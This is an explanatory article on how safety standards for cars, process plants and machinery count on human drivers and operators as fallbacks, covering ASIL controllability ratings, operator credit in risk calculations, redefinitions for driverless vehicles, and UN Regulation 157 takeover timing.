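# Human fallback assumptions in safety standards for autonomous systems

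## What safety standards are and where people enter them

A safety standard is a published document that sets out how to make a kind of product or system acceptably safe, and how to demonstrate that it is. Engineers follow these standards when they build lifts, boilers, cars, medical devices and robots. Committees wrote many of them for equipment with a person close by, such as a driver or plant operator, who can notice trouble and act. Autonomous systems may have no such person. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) defines an autonomous system as one that can make its own decisions and act on them without human supervision or control.

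A human fallback is the person a design or safety argument relies on to act when the automation fails or meets something it cannot handle. Some safety standards depend on one and some recent ones expressly do not, so each standard needs to be checked separately.

### Who writes standards, and what gives them force

Two international bodies publish most of the relevant standards. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) covers electrical and electronic technology, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers nearly everything else. Their members are national bodies, such as the British Standards Institution (BSI), which send experts to committees and vote on drafts. Three other organisations also write standards: IEEE, a professional association of engineers; SAE International, its counterpart for vehicle engineers; and UL, an American testing and standards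 organisation whose UL 4600 covers safety arguments for fully automated vehicles.

The same standard is often published under several names. BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety related systems* (2010), for example, is the British edition of a European standard and is identical in wording to the IEC original. BSI also writes its own standards, such as BS 8611, a guide to the ethical design of robots.

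A standard does not become mandatory just because IEC publishes it. The foreword to *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) describes IEC publications as "recommendations for international use". IEC leaves product certification to independent bodies and accepts no responsibility for their work.

A safety standard's legal force comes from outside the document. A safety regulator judging whether a company did enough may use a well-known standard as the measure of what was reasonable, or "accepted good practice" (IEC, 2022). The link is tighter in civil aviation, where manufacturers get aircraft software approved mainly by complying with DO-178C, a document from the American body RTCA, as Fisher and colleagues note. In the European Union, the Commission can harmonise a standard by listing it under a particular law, and a manufacturer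 who follows the listed standard is then presumed to have met the corresponding legal requirements. IEC 61508, the most influential standard on safety-related control systems, does not have that status under any EU directive, according to the technology company Gofore's blog post *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025). Industry still uses it widely, and testing firms assess components against it. United Nations vehicle regulations, by contrast, are themselves law in the countries that apply them.

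Legal weight is therefore uneven. Fisher and colleagues point out that many standards exist which no regulator ever uses.

Access is uneven too. IEC (2026) charges 2,088 Swiss francs for the complete set of its process-industry standard. UN regulations are free to read, and IEEE offers several standards in its ethics series (numbered from 7000) for free through IEEE GET. Some national editions of IEC texts are also public, though they can lag behind; BIS's *Safety of Machinery* (2023), from the Bureau of Indian Standards, corresponds to an IEC text of 2005. For IEC 61508, ISO 26262, BS 8611 and most of the ISO robot standards, the public sees a preview with the foreword and scope, a catalogue entry, and whatever researchers have published about the rest. Public debate about how these standards treat people rests largely on that material. Readers can easily check claims about a standard's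 scope, but usually not claims about clauses deep inside it.

### Functional safety and the safe state

The IEC defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a system or piece of equipment operating correctly in response to its inputs. It includes a light beam that cuts a saw's motor when a hand crosses it, since the beam protects people only if the sensor, the electronics and the switch all work. It does not include a fixed fence around the saw, which protects people without responding to any input.

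To specify a safety function, engineers first state what it must do. In IEC's example, a valve must open within two seconds once the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar. They then state how dependably the function must work, on a scale of four safety integrity levels. A function at level 1 makes the accident between 10 and 100 times rarer, and one at level 4 between 10,000 and 100,000 times rarer. Engineers call this multiple the risk reduction factor. If a machine without protection would kill someone about once in ten years, a function with a factor of 80 would reduce the frequency to about once in 800 years, but would not make the accident less severe.

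Most safety functions work by bringing the machine to a safe state, a condition in which it poses no unreasonable risk. The International Labour Organization (ILO) Encyclopaedia describes the usual sequence: a sensor detects an unsafe condition such as overspeed, and the electronics command the actuators, which remove power from the motor. The formal definitions of a safe state give little detail. A glossary from the equipment maker Schneider Electric quotes the process-industry standard's definition as "State of the process when safety is achieved", which leaves the designer to work out what that state is.

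A saw or a conveyor belt can usually be made safe by switching it off, and a person can then clear the jam and restart it. But a car that cuts its power in the middle lane of a motorway creates a new hazard, and an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. Jenihhin, Sonza Reorda and colleagues (2019), in *Challenges of Reliability Assessment and Enhancement in Autonomous Systems*, observe that severe failures often force designers of autonomous systems to go beyond fail-safe behaviour and make the system fail-operational, meaning able to keep working safely after a fault, perhaps with reduced performance.

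### IEC 61508 and its descendants

IEC 61508 first appeared in the late 1990s, and the current edition dates from 2010. It applies to electrical, electronic and programmable systems that carry out safety functions, whatever the industry. IEC meant it from the start as a parent text from which committees in particular sectors could develop their own standards, and they did:

| Sector | Descendant of IEC 61508 |
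|---|---|
| Cars | ISO 26262 |
| Process plants (chemicals, oil and gas) | IEC 61511 |
| Machinery | IEC 62061 |
| Railways | IEC 62279 (signalling and control software) |
| Nuclear power | IEC 61513 |

CENELEC (2007), the European electrotechnical standards body, formally accepts the process, machinery and nuclear standards as sector versions of IEC 61508. Jenihhin and colleagues trace the car and railway standards to IEC 61508 as well. *Functional Safety*, by the certification company TÜV NORD, also includes IEC 60601, for medical devices, in this family. ISO 13482, for personal care robots, and BS 8611 are outside the family and come from other committees with different starting points.

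Under the scope clause in IEC's draft of Part 4 (2025), a sector committee should use the parent standard, IEC 61508, wherever applicable, but the parent's requirements apply only if the committee refers to them or includes them in its own publication. A sector standard can therefore drop an assumption about people that the parent makes, or add one that the parent lacks, so readers cannot determine what ISO 26262 expects of a driver from IEC 61508 alone.

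The parent text gives little detail about what it expects of people. According to a note to the scope in IEC's draft of Part 1 (2025), a person can form part of a safety-related system, but the document does not consider the related human-factor requirements in detail. The draft requires designers to consider "the influence of humans on the achievement of functional safety". Its new human-factor requirements cover only the hazard and risk analysis, the early stage at which engineers list what could go wrong. Beyond that, it refers readers to outside guidance. The draft of Part 4 adds a definition of human error as a discrepancy between the action a person took or omitted and the intended or required one.

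That definition fits people's other role in functional safety, as a source of failure. IEC's overview lists human error among the causes of systematic failure, alongside software errors and incorrect specifications. It also reports a study by the British safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, of 34 incidents involving control systems. The primary cause was the specification in 44% of them, design and implementation in 15%, and installation and commissioning in 6%. More than 60% of the failures were therefore present before the equipment entered service. The sample is small and comes from chemical plant and machinery, so the exact shares will not apply to robots or cars. The study does suggest that the people most often responsible for a dangerous control system are those who specify it, and an operator may then have to cope with what they left out.

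The third edition is not yet in force. IEC's catalogue entry for the third edition of Part 1 (2026) lists 13 November 2026 as the close of voting, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 for publication. The new edition addresses artificial intelligence, which it sorts into three software technology classes. In the 2025 draft, the standard applies to class I software, and to class II software only in combination with a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The draft's scope makes no such provision for class III software, though its integrity levels can still apply to the hardware that runs it.

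### Levels of driving automation

Standards for cars are the most explicit about who the fallback is. SAE J3016, which ISO and SAE have also issued as ISO/SAE PAS 22736, sorts driving automation into six levels.

| SAE level | What the person does | Who is the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Drives | The driver |
| 1, driver assistance | Drives, while the system handles either steering or speed | The driver |
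| 2, partial automation | Watches the road throughout, while the system handles both | The driver, at any moment |
| 3, conditional automation | May look away, but must respond when the car signals | A fallback-ready user |
| 4, high automation | Nothing, within the system's stated conditions | The system |
| 5, full automation | Nothing, wherever a person could drive | The system |

Levels 3 and 4 differ in whether a person must be ready to take over. At level 3, the car issues a takeover request (called a transition demand in UN rules), and the fallback-ready user, who need not have been watching, must resume control. At level 4, nobody has to respond, and the car must bring itself to a stable, usually stopped state called the minimal risk condition.

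The "stated conditions" at level 4 are the operational design domain, meaning the places, weather, speeds and other circumstances for which the maker designed the function. A shuttle's domain might be one business park, in daylight, below 30 km/h. Jenihhin and colleagues present the idea as a way to make real-world variety manageable by dividing it into a countable number of domains, defined by factors such as terrain, weather and means of communication. The domain also marks where responsibility moves, since a level 3 car that is about to leave its domain can hand control to a person, while a level 4 car has to handle the situation without one.

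J3016 is a classification that assigns the role of fallback but sets no test of whether a person can perform it, so a car can be correctly classified as level 3 even if its user is asleep. The scale also does not transfer neatly to other machines. Fisher and colleagues use a version for autonomous systems in general that only roughly follows SAE's, and they had to add a "low autonomy" level for simple tasks that a machine does alone, with no human ready to take over.

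### Four jobs for people

Across these documents, people do four kinds of work.

One reason safety standards include people is to reduce a calculated risk. For example, if a cruise control fails and the car begins to accelerate, the driver can brake. If engineers can assume that nearly every driver would manage this, they can rate the fault as less dangerous and develop the function to less strict requirements. ISO 26262 has a grade for this, called controllability.

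People also take over on request. For example, a car driving itself along a motorway may reach roadworks it cannot interpret and signal to the person behind the wheel, who puts down a phone and steers.

People also supervise machines and stop them when something goes wrong. For example, a worker who sees a colleague's sleeve catch in a packing machine may press the emergency stop without being prompted. This protection depends on someone watching, or at least being near enough to notice, and on a stop control within reach. The IEC lists emergency stopping systems for machinery among its typical examples of safety-related systems.

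The last job is to judge what to do when rules conflict. When a fallen tree blocks the lane and a solid line forbids crossing to the other side, a driver checks that the road ahead is clear and crosses. Fisher and colleagues use a similar case to distinguish ordinary rule-following from the reasoning a system needs when it may be right to break a rule.

These jobs require different abilities, so evidence that people are good at one is poor evidence that they are good at the others. Braking hard requires fast reflexes, resuming control requires quickly understanding an unfamiliar scene, supervision requires sustained attention, and breaking a rule well requires some understanding of the rule's purpose.

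### Requirements on people and assumptions about them

A standard can rely on a person explicitly or implicitly. The level 3 user's duty to respond is an explicit requirement, so a regulator can ask how long the user has to respond, a laboratory can measure whether users respond in time, and a designer who removes the user knows precisely what the replacement must do.

Fisher and colleagues argue that system requirements often under-specify how the human part of the system should behave. They say everyone assumes that a trained driver, pilot or operator will behave professionally, yet no requirement spells out what that means. Their examples include the assumptions that a pilot knows passengers need time to fasten their seat belts, can tell that a sound is bad without having heard it before, and wants to avoid a crash. Licensing examiners may never test for these traits because nearly everyone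 has them.

Unless somebody builds them in, software lacks the unwritten rules that a human operator follows. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a drone that is about to crash near a geofence, a virtual boundary that it must not cross. A competent remote operator would tell air traffic control and fly the drone across the boundary into an unpopulated area to avoid crashing among people. A drone that follows only its written rules would stay inside the boundary and crash into the crowd. It can do so while meeting every written requirement, because the requirement to put people's safety ahead of the boundary was never written down.

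## People as a number in the risk calculation

Some standards state the human contribution explicitly. ISO 26262 grades how well drivers can cope with each kind of fault. The standards for process plants let an operator's response to an alarm count as a protective measure with its own probability of failure. In both industries, the value assigned to the person affects how dependable the equipment has to be, and a design without the person has to reduce the risk by other means.

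### How ISO 26262 grades a hazard

Engineers begin the hazard analysis and risk assessment of a vehicle function by listing the ways it could malfunction, as Schildbach explains in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018). An electric motor might, for example, drive the wheels when nobody has pressed the accelerator. The engineers then consider each malfunction in different driving situations, since this one is more dangerous behind a cyclist at a junction than on an empty road. A malfunction combined with a situation makes a hazardous event, and the engineers give each one three ratings.

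Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries). Exposure runs from E0 (almost never) to E4 (very frequently) and measures how often the vehicle is in the situation, not how often the fault occurs. Engineers can take many exposure values from standard tables, such as those of the German Association of the Automotive Industry. Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). Schildbach describes the driver assumed in this rating as average, in suitable condition and with standard driver training.

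Engineers usually quote the controllability classes as shares of drivers. At C1, at least 99% of drivers can avoid the harm. At C2 at least 90% can, and at C3 fewer than 90% can. These limits are in the part of the standard that ISO sells. According to the free preview of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the analysis covers only hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. It excludes how well a function performs when nothing has failed, as well as unique systems in special vehicles, such as those for drivers with disabilities.

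The three ratings together determine the automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL. Schildbach's shortcut for reading the standard's table is to add the three class numbers. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest grade, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. If the sum is 6 or less, or if any rating is zero, the hazardous event gets no ASIL and falls under "quality management" (QM), which means ordinary good engineering practice is enough.

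Suppose the motor fault would push a car into people at a crossing in everyday town traffic. The severity is S3 and the exposure is E4, so the grade depends only on how well drivers can prevent the collision.

| Controllability | Drivers who can avoid harm | Sum of S, E and C | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Practically all | Not used | QM |
| C1 | 99% or more | 3 + 4 + 1 = 8 | ASIL B |
| C2 | 90% to 99% | 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 | ASIL C |
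| C3 | Fewer than 90% | 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 | ASIL D |

Developers have to meet the requirements of the assigned grade. For random hardware faults that could violate the safety requirement, Schildbach gives target rates of 10 per billion hours of operation at ASIL D and 100 per billion at ASIL C and B. Manufacturers can also rely on a component's record in the field, where the permitted incident rate rises tenfold with each step down, from 1 per billion hours at D to 10 at C, 100 at B and 1,000 at A. A step in controllability also represents about a tenfold difference, since up to 1% of drivers fail at C1 and up to 10% at C2. In effect, the standard lets engineers relax the machine's target tenfold if one-tenth as many drivers would fail.

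C3 has no lower limit on the share of drivers who could handle a fault. A fault that 85% of drivers could handle gets the same rating as one that nobody could, so the scale does not distinguish a vehicle whose driver is struggling from one with no driver.

### Designing faults that drivers can handle

Controllability is also the factor engineers most often try to change. According to Monkhouse's doctoral thesis, *Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes* (2022), engineers can rarely alter how severe an accident would be or how often a car is in a given situation. Safety measures therefore usually work by keeping a fault small enough for the driver to manage.

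An engine controller, for example, compares the torque the driver has requested with the torque the engine delivers. Monkhouse gives a typical target that the car's acceleration must not exceed the driver's demand by more than 1.5 m/s² for longer than one second. If the mismatch grows too large, the controller limits the engine or shuts it down, and the driver can ease off the pedal or brake in the meantime. Similarly, if air suspension sticks at its off-road height, the car warns the driver that it will handle differently, or limits its speed to a range in which people can still control it.

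Cars with a separate motor in each wheel can have a less familiar fault, in which one side pulls harder than the other and the car turns. *Agonising Over ASILS* (2018), from the motor maker Protean Electric, compares the driver's likely response, mainly correcting the steering and perhaps braking a little, with the response to a gust of wind. The outcome depends partly on how strong the turning force is. Engineers took limits for this force from tests of driver responses, and Monkhouse reports that they converted these into a maximum power difference of 30 kW per tonne of vehicle, which the motor electronics can monitor directly.

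This is a reasonable way to design a car that someone is driving, but it defines the safety requirement relative to the driver. "No more than 1.5 m/s² beyond the driver's demand" has no meaning in a driverless vehicle, so its developers need another reference. Monkhouse suggests requirements that an observer outside the car could check, such as a minimum time gap to the vehicle ahead.

### Where the controllability rating comes from

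The rating usually starts as expert opinion. Monkhouse says the industry relies heavily on subjective judgement, with specialists combining what they know about the function with their experience of vehicle handling. She defends this for conventional cars because the products have changed slowly and the controls have stayed much the same for a century. A specialist who rates a loss of power steering can draw on decades of similar faults.

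Some early research supports experts' ratings of controllability. Monkhouse traces the automotive use of the concept to DRIVE, a group of European research projects in the early 1990s. DRIVE sorted faults into five categories, from "nuisance only" to uncontrollable, and assumed that accidents become more likely as control becomes harder. A later project, CAST, confirmed this relationship in vehicle simulations, and its results correlated with ratings that experts had made at their desks beforehand. The simulated hazards all arose in cars with a driver fully in charge.

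*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assembled 3,000 hazard assessments from industrial car projects, all about unintended drive force or torque. Two functional-safety engineers, trained on common rules, reviewed each case independently. They agreed on about 90% of all entries, not just those for controllability, and a senior engineer settled the rest. The reviewers were checking assessments that other engineers had already made, so specialists making their own might agree less often.

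Wu and colleagues also asked nine language models to produce the ratings. The best score for controllability was 0.216, against 0.514 for severity, on a scale where 1 is perfect and each class counts equally. The researchers name misjudged controllability as one of the two main sources of error. Asking the models to write out their reasoning made the ratings worse overall. The share of hazards with a true grade of ASIL A to C that the models marked as QM rose from 14.9% to 41.0%. This error is dangerous because a QM grade removes the special safety requirements altogether.

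Manufacturers can also test a controllability rating on drivers. They bring people to a track or simulator, introduce the fault without warning, and check whether each driver avoids a defined outcome such as leaving the lane. The *Code of Practice for the Development of Automated Driving Functions* (Cao, Griffon and colleagues, 2021), a European guide mainly from car makers and suppliers, covers controllability under the same topic as "customer clinics", which are trials with ordinary users.

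Such a test commonly uses 20 drivers, all of whom have to pass. Let p be the true share of drivers who can handle the fault. If the drivers are a random sample, the chance that all 20 pass is p²⁰, which drops to 5% when p is about 0.86. If all 20 pass, we can therefore be 95% confident that at least about 86% of drivers can handle the fault.

That is less than the 90% limit for C2. Demonstrating 90% by the same reasoning would take 29 passes in a row, and demonstrating the 99% for C1 would take 299. A 20-driver test can support a C2 rating that engineers already have other reasons to accept, but it cannot establish one alone, and it provides very little evidence for C1.

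The test is better at catching bad faults. If only 80% of drivers could cope, all 20 volunteers would pass in about one test in a hundred. It also often fails decent designs, because a fault that 95% of drivers can handle would still produce at least one failure in nearly two tests out of three. All these figures depend on the volunteers resembling the people who will buy the car. Volunteers on a test track know they are in a trial, and are probably more alert than a commuter on the way home.

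### Plant operators as a layer of protection

In a chemical plant, the person is usually a control room operator who has to respond to an alarm. IEC 61511 and IEC 62682, a standard on alarm management, together cover this situation. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) applies both in its guidance to inspectors.

HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* treats the alarm and the response as a single function, which includes the sensor, the alarm display, the operator's action, and the equipment that carries it out, such as a valve. The operator never hears the alarm if the sensor fails, and even a correct decision has no effect if the valve sticks.

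HSE classes an alarm function as "low integrity" if it makes an accident up to ten times rarer, which is a risk reduction factor of up to 10. Such a function still needs more documentation, training, maintenance and testing than a general alarm. If the plant's owner claims a factor above 10, the whole function, including the operator, becomes a safety instrumented system, the process industry's term for instruments and controls that carry out safety functions. IEC 61511 allows an operator to be part of such a system, but its requirements then apply to the entire chain. The definition of a *Safety Related Alarm* from EEMUA, the British engineering users' association, requires the complete function, including the operator's action, to fail less than 10% of the time on average and meet safety integrity level 1 or higher.

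The limit is consistent with regulators' estimates of human error. Older HSE guidance on control systems takes 0.1 as the typical probability that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action. Exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, together with regular monitoring, may reduce this to 0.01 at best.

An operator who fails one time in ten limits the function to a risk reduction factor of 10, even if the hardware never fails. To claim more, the owner needs a lower operator failure rate and good hardware. If the operator fails 5% of the time and the hardware 2%, the function works in 0.95 × 0.98 = 93.1% of cases. It fails in 6.9%, which gives a factor of about 14. Even with the best operator failure rate of 0.01, the factor stays below 100, however reliable the hardware is.

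HSE's newer guidance does not specify what reliability a plant should assign to its operators. It warns that formal methods for estimating human error require expertise to apply and are open to user error. The risk calculation therefore depends on a reliability figure that comes more from convention than from measurement at the plant.

Owners must meet several conditions before they can count the operator in the risk calculation. *Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety* (Rajeshkumar M., 2026) lists them from American industry guidance. The operator who responds must not be the person who caused the problem. The alarm must be clear, the response must be written down, and the operator must be trained in it. There must also be evidence that people can detect the problem and act within the process safety time, the period between the first deviation and the point at which the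 plant becomes unsafe. For safety alarms, the older HSE guidance also calls for an alarm system separate from the ordinary process controls, a display that stays visible while the alarm is active, and a stated and verified operator workload.

Whether an operator's response counts in the risk calculation often depends on how much time the operator has. According to Rajeshkumar M., the operator should have 10 to 15 minutes under the standards. Rajeshkumar M. still accepts two minutes for closing a valve if testing and training show that people consistently manage it. If there are only ten seconds, the function has to be automatic.

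When the conditions hold, engineers can multiply the layers together. Take a pressure vessel whose cooling fails 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. An operator responds to the alarm and fails one time in ten. If that happens, a relief valve opens, and it fails one time in a hundred. The vessel then bursts at this rate:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year, or once in 10,000 years.

Without the operator, the calculation becomes 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year, or once in 1,000 years. The accident is ten times more frequent, although no equipment has changed. To restore the original figure, the owner needs an automatic shutdown that fails no more than one time in ten. This is a modest requirement by the standards of functional safety, and it is fairly easy to specify because the operator's task was already written down.

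The multiplication works only if the layers fail independently. Suppose one in ten of the relief valve's failures has a cause that also keeps the operator from responding, such as a botched maintenance job that blocks the valve and disables the alarm. The chance that both layers fail then rises from 0.001 to about 0.0019, and accidents become almost twice as frequent.

People also enter the calculation as a cause of accidents. Rajeshkumar M. gives typical rates for operator errors that start an accident sequence: about 0.01 a year for a simple task with a clear procedure, 0.1 for a moderately complex one, and 0.3 to 1.0 for a complex or stressful one. In the article's worked example, an operator closes a feed valve by mistake 0.1 times a year, and an operator's response to the resulting alarm is credited with cutting the risk by a factor of 10. The example doesn't mention a second operator.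 If the same person makes the mistake and responds to the alarm, the article's rule on independence forbids that credit, and the automatic trip behind the alarm must provide ten times the risk reduction the article calculates.

Plant operators receive less credit than drivers. A C1 rating implies that at most one driver in a hundred fails, and HSE expects no better from a plant operator, even under exceptional care. The comparison is inexact because braking is a daily habit, while a rare alarm may need diagnosis first, and because the car figure counts people who can cope rather than occasions when a response fails. Still, a plant owner can train operators, write procedures for them and check their workload, while a car maker can do almost none of this for its buyers.

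### Workers who can step out of the way

Machinery standards use a simpler version of the same idea. Engineers rating a press or a robot cell under ISO 13849 consider how badly it could injure someone, how often people are near it, and whether a person could avoid the harm. They rate avoidance as either possible under specific conditions or scarcely possible. If the injury would be serious and exposure is frequent, a rating of "scarcely possible" raises the required performance level from d to e, the highest. IEC 62061 uses points. Its 2005 edition gives 1 if avoidance is probable, 3 if it is rarely possible and 5 if it is impossible. The points count towards a total that, with the severity, determines the safety integrity level.

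This judgement usually concerns the person in danger, not the operator. A worker may be able to step back from a slow robot arm but not from a fast one. Removing the operator therefore does not automatically change the rating, as long as people nearby can still see the hazard coming and get away. Engineers have to reconsider the rating if the machine moves into a public place, because passers-by lack the worker's training and may not recognise the danger.

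### Vehicles with no driver

Nobody in a driverless car can brake when the motor fault occurs, so engineers have to decide what to enter for controllability. Monkhouse describes three unstated assumptions in the industry's approach. The approach assumes that the driver is always in control of the car and responsible for it, that the driver, as part of the control loop, stays aware of the vehicle's surroundings, and that a faulty system can switch itself off and leave the driver to carry on.

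These assumptions weaken well before cars stop needing a driver. Lane-keeping assistance, for example, steers a car back when it drifts. Engineers may have rated a loss of power steering assuming that the driver is attentive and can steer harder. But, as Monkhouse points out, a driver who needs help to stay in lane has probably already lost track of the situation. The old rating may no longer be right, even though the power steering is unchanged. At level 3, the rating also depends on how quickly people can take over.

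Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety*, warn about components that engineers rated on the assumption that a person would be driving. A developer who adds automated driving to an existing car inherits these ratings. Where a rating relied on a competent driver, the original safety argument now holds only if the automation can do what that driver would have done. For example, drivers press harder on the brake when its power assistance fails, hold the car straight after a tyre bursts, reach the roadside despite a smashed windscreen, and steer to a stop by starlight when the headlights go out.

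The developer may not know which abilities the argument requires, because the analysis belongs to the car maker or its suppliers and a company selling an automation kit may never see it. Koopman and colleagues recommend obtaining the assumptions or reconstructing them. If neither is possible, developers should analyse the vehicle's components for faults that the automation would have to handle. They should also treat defects reported on comparable production cars as credible, including uncommanded acceleration, slow brakes and a drivetrain that reports the opposite of the car's actual direction.

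One response to the missing driver is to rate every hazard C3. Schildbach expects the controllability rating to rise to C3 in general from level 3 upwards, because the person on board may have a disability or no driving training. The motor fault would then go from ASIL B or C to ASIL D. This approach follows the existing standard and needs no new definition. It also avoids relying on an ability that nobody has demonstrated, which is the right default when an error could kill someone.

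Shah and Ibarra (2025), in *Controllability and Driving Automation*, focus on components that contribute nothing to automated driving. Such a component has the same functions and fails in the same ways whether or not the car drives itself, but its required grade rises because there is no longer a driver. This increases suppliers' development costs and makes existing parts harder to reuse. Shah and Ibarra say that manufacturers must either assume the worst case or use a method that does not conform to the standard. They would prefer a definition of controllability that also covers vehicles without human intervention.

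Rating every hazard C3 is expensive and still leaves gaps. A headlight system built to ASIL D will fail less often, but when it does fail, the car still has to stop safely in the dark. ISO 26262 normally does not cover a burst tyre, because no electronic malfunction caused it. Stricter component grades therefore cannot replace the list of driver abilities that Koopman and colleagues want developers to reconstruct.

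The argument for redefining controllability is that something other than a driver can prevent harm. A car with an independent backup braking system is safer than one without, and rating both C3 hides the difference. Some researchers already use the word more broadly. *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety Analysis with Generative AI* (2024) describes it as the ability of "the driver or system" to prevent or mitigate a hazard. Monkhouse also wants a precise new definition. She considers controllability relevant from level 1 to level 4, where she sees the driver and the automation as sharing the task of keeping the vehicle safe. She excludes level 5, where the person has handed over control completely.

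*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) proposes a detailed replacement for controllability. Three of the six authors work for Torc Robotics, a self-driving truck company owned by Daimler Truck, so they have a practical interest in the outcome. The paper splits controllability into two parts. Transferability, graded T0 to T3, is the vehicle's ability to pass control to a backup that brings it to a safe state in time. Predictability, graded P0 to P3, is how well other road users can anticipate what the vehicle will do, so that they can respond. On both scales, 0 is best.

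To combine the transferability and predictability ratings, engineers start with the transferability number, add nothing for P0 or P1, 1 for P2 and 2 for P3, and cap the result at 3. A truck with a reliable but limited backup (T1) and mostly predictable behaviour (P1) is therefore rated C1. With S3 and E4, C1 would correspond to ASIL B, while C3 would require ASIL D. If the truck's behaviour confuses cyclists in certain streets and its predictability rating worsens to P2, the result is C2 and ASIL C.

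To guard against optimistic claims, the method has engineers compare the backup's claimed class with the class that tests support in a particular setting. A truck designed to pull onto the hard shoulder might rate T1 on most motorways but only T2 where roadworks have closed the shoulder. If the tested class is one level worse than the claimed class, the developers have to qualify the claim, test further or keep the truck off such roads. If it is two levels worse, the claim is invalid in that setting unless the design or the permitted roads change.

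The classes are still loosely defined. T1 means that the transfer is "usually achieved" in time, with no fixed percentage comparable to the 99% for C1, and the paper leaves the thresholds for others to calibrate. It also presents its combination rule as only one option and discusses an alternative in which the worse of the two grades decides. A vehicle at T0 and P3 would then get C3 instead of C2, and an S3, E4 hazard would move from ASIL C to ASIL D. Because the choice of rule can change the ASIL, it needs better support than a preference for one kind of evidence.

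Another difficulty is that a backup controller is itself a machine, with electronics and software that can fail, perhaps for the same reason as the main system. A driver is not part of the design, so nobody has to build one to an ASIL. Drivers also differ, so a situation that one cannot handle may be manageable for another, while identical software is likely to fail across a whole fleet. Shinde and colleagues recognise part of this problem. In general, they do not let a backup that has improved the controllability rating also count as the safety measure that satisfies the resulting ASIL. They say their rating is supplementary evidence and leaves the standard's ASIL procedure unchanged, although they also want it to inform the choice of controllability class.

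ISO 26262 already has another way to account for a backup. Schildbach describes ASIL decomposition, in which engineers assign lower grades to two elements if each can meet the safety requirement alone and the two are sufficiently independent. A developer could rate the motor fault C3, accept ASIL D for the vehicle as a whole, and then divide that requirement between the main controller and its backup. The backup counts only after someone has shown that it is independent, and it has its own grade. This is the safer choice for a vehicle designed without a driver from the start. It is less useful to the suppliers Shah and Ibarra have in mind, who sell the same part to many manufacturers and may not know what backup, if any, each vehicle will have.

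## Handing control back to a person

An engineer who rates controllability assumes the driver is already steering when the fault occurs. A level 3 user, however, may be watching a film and have to resume driving because the car cannot continue. Under the UN rules on driver assistance (published on EUR-Lex), assistance never replaces the driver, and only an automated driving system may let the driver disengage from driving.

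A takeover begins when the system detects that it is reaching a limit. It warns the person and keeps driving while it waits. The person notices the warning, looks up, works out what is happening, decides what to do and does it. The system then either confirms that the person has control or stops the car.

### One takeover, second by second

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) gives the timing of this chain in seconds. It covers the approval of automated lane keeping systems, which steer a car within its lane and control its speed for long periods without input from the driver. The original version limited these systems to 60 km/h. The current series of amendments, in force since January 2023, allows up to 130 km/h, but a system may exceed 60 km/h only if it can also change lanes to reach a stopping place. The driver can activate the system only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and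 have a physical barrier between opposing traffic.

Suppose such a car comes to roadworks that it cannot handle. The regulation requires the system to recognise every situation in which it has to hand back control, and the manufacturer must declare the types of situation. For a planned event, such as the end of the motorway, the takeover request must come early enough for the car to stop before it gets there if nobody responds. For an unplanned event, such as roadworks, bad weather or a load falling from a lorry, the request must come as soon as the system detects the event. This step requires nothing of the person, but everything the person does later depends on it, because the system makes no request if it mistakes the roadworks for open road.

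The takeover request must include a visual signal and either a sound or a vibration. Within four seconds it must become more intense and include a vibration, unless the car is standing still. The driver therefore has to be able to perceive these signals. A manufacturer may start with a light and a sound, but a deaf driver looking out of the side window could miss both and notice the request only when the vibration began, with perhaps six seconds left. *Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss* (2026) combines visual signals with nine vibrating elements in the driver's seat, which can be activated in different sequences.

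The car must also suspend whatever the driver was watching on its built-in displays, but it has no control over a phone or a book.

The system keeps driving while it waits for the driver to take over. It may slow down, but it must not stop unless the situation requires it. If the driver does not respond, the system begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre" no earlier than ten seconds after the request. The car turns on its hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 m/s². The distances below assume that the car holds its speed until the manoeuvre begins and then brakes at that limit.

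| Time since the request | What happens | Distance at 60 km/h | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Light, plus sound or vibration | 0 m | 0 m |
| 4 s at the latest | Stronger warning, with vibration | 67 m | 144 m |
| 10 s at the earliest | Stop manoeuvre begins | 167 m | 361 m |
| 14 s or 19 s | Car stands still | About 200 m | About 520 m |

The regulation allows time for the person to understand the scene and choose a response, but it does not require the system to check whether the person has done either. A driver can take over by taking hold of the steering wheel, provided the system confirms that the driver is attentive. The driver counts as attentive if their eyes are mainly on the road ahead, their eyes are on the mirrors, or their head is turned mainly towards the driving task. The driver can also override the system by steering, or by braking or accelerating with a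 hand on the wheel. The system then switches off completely and may not drop into a lower level of assistance that keeps steering, although emergency braking and similar functions stay active.

### Checking that someone is available

The regulation requires the car to check that the driver is available to take over. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt, the car must issue a takeover request. The system must also monitor the driver's availability through signs such as blinking, eye closure, deliberate head or body movements, and use of the controls. If fewer than two of these signs have shown the driver to be available within the last 30 seconds, the car gives a distinctive warning. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, the car issues a takeover request.

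Suppose a driver loses consciousness just after the last sign of availability, and the manufacturer uses the full time allowed at each stage. The warning starts after 30 seconds, the request after 45 and the stop manoeuvre after 55. At 130 km/h, the car covers about two kilometres before the stop manoeuvre begins. A good system would detect closed eyes sooner, and the regulation lets it act at any time.

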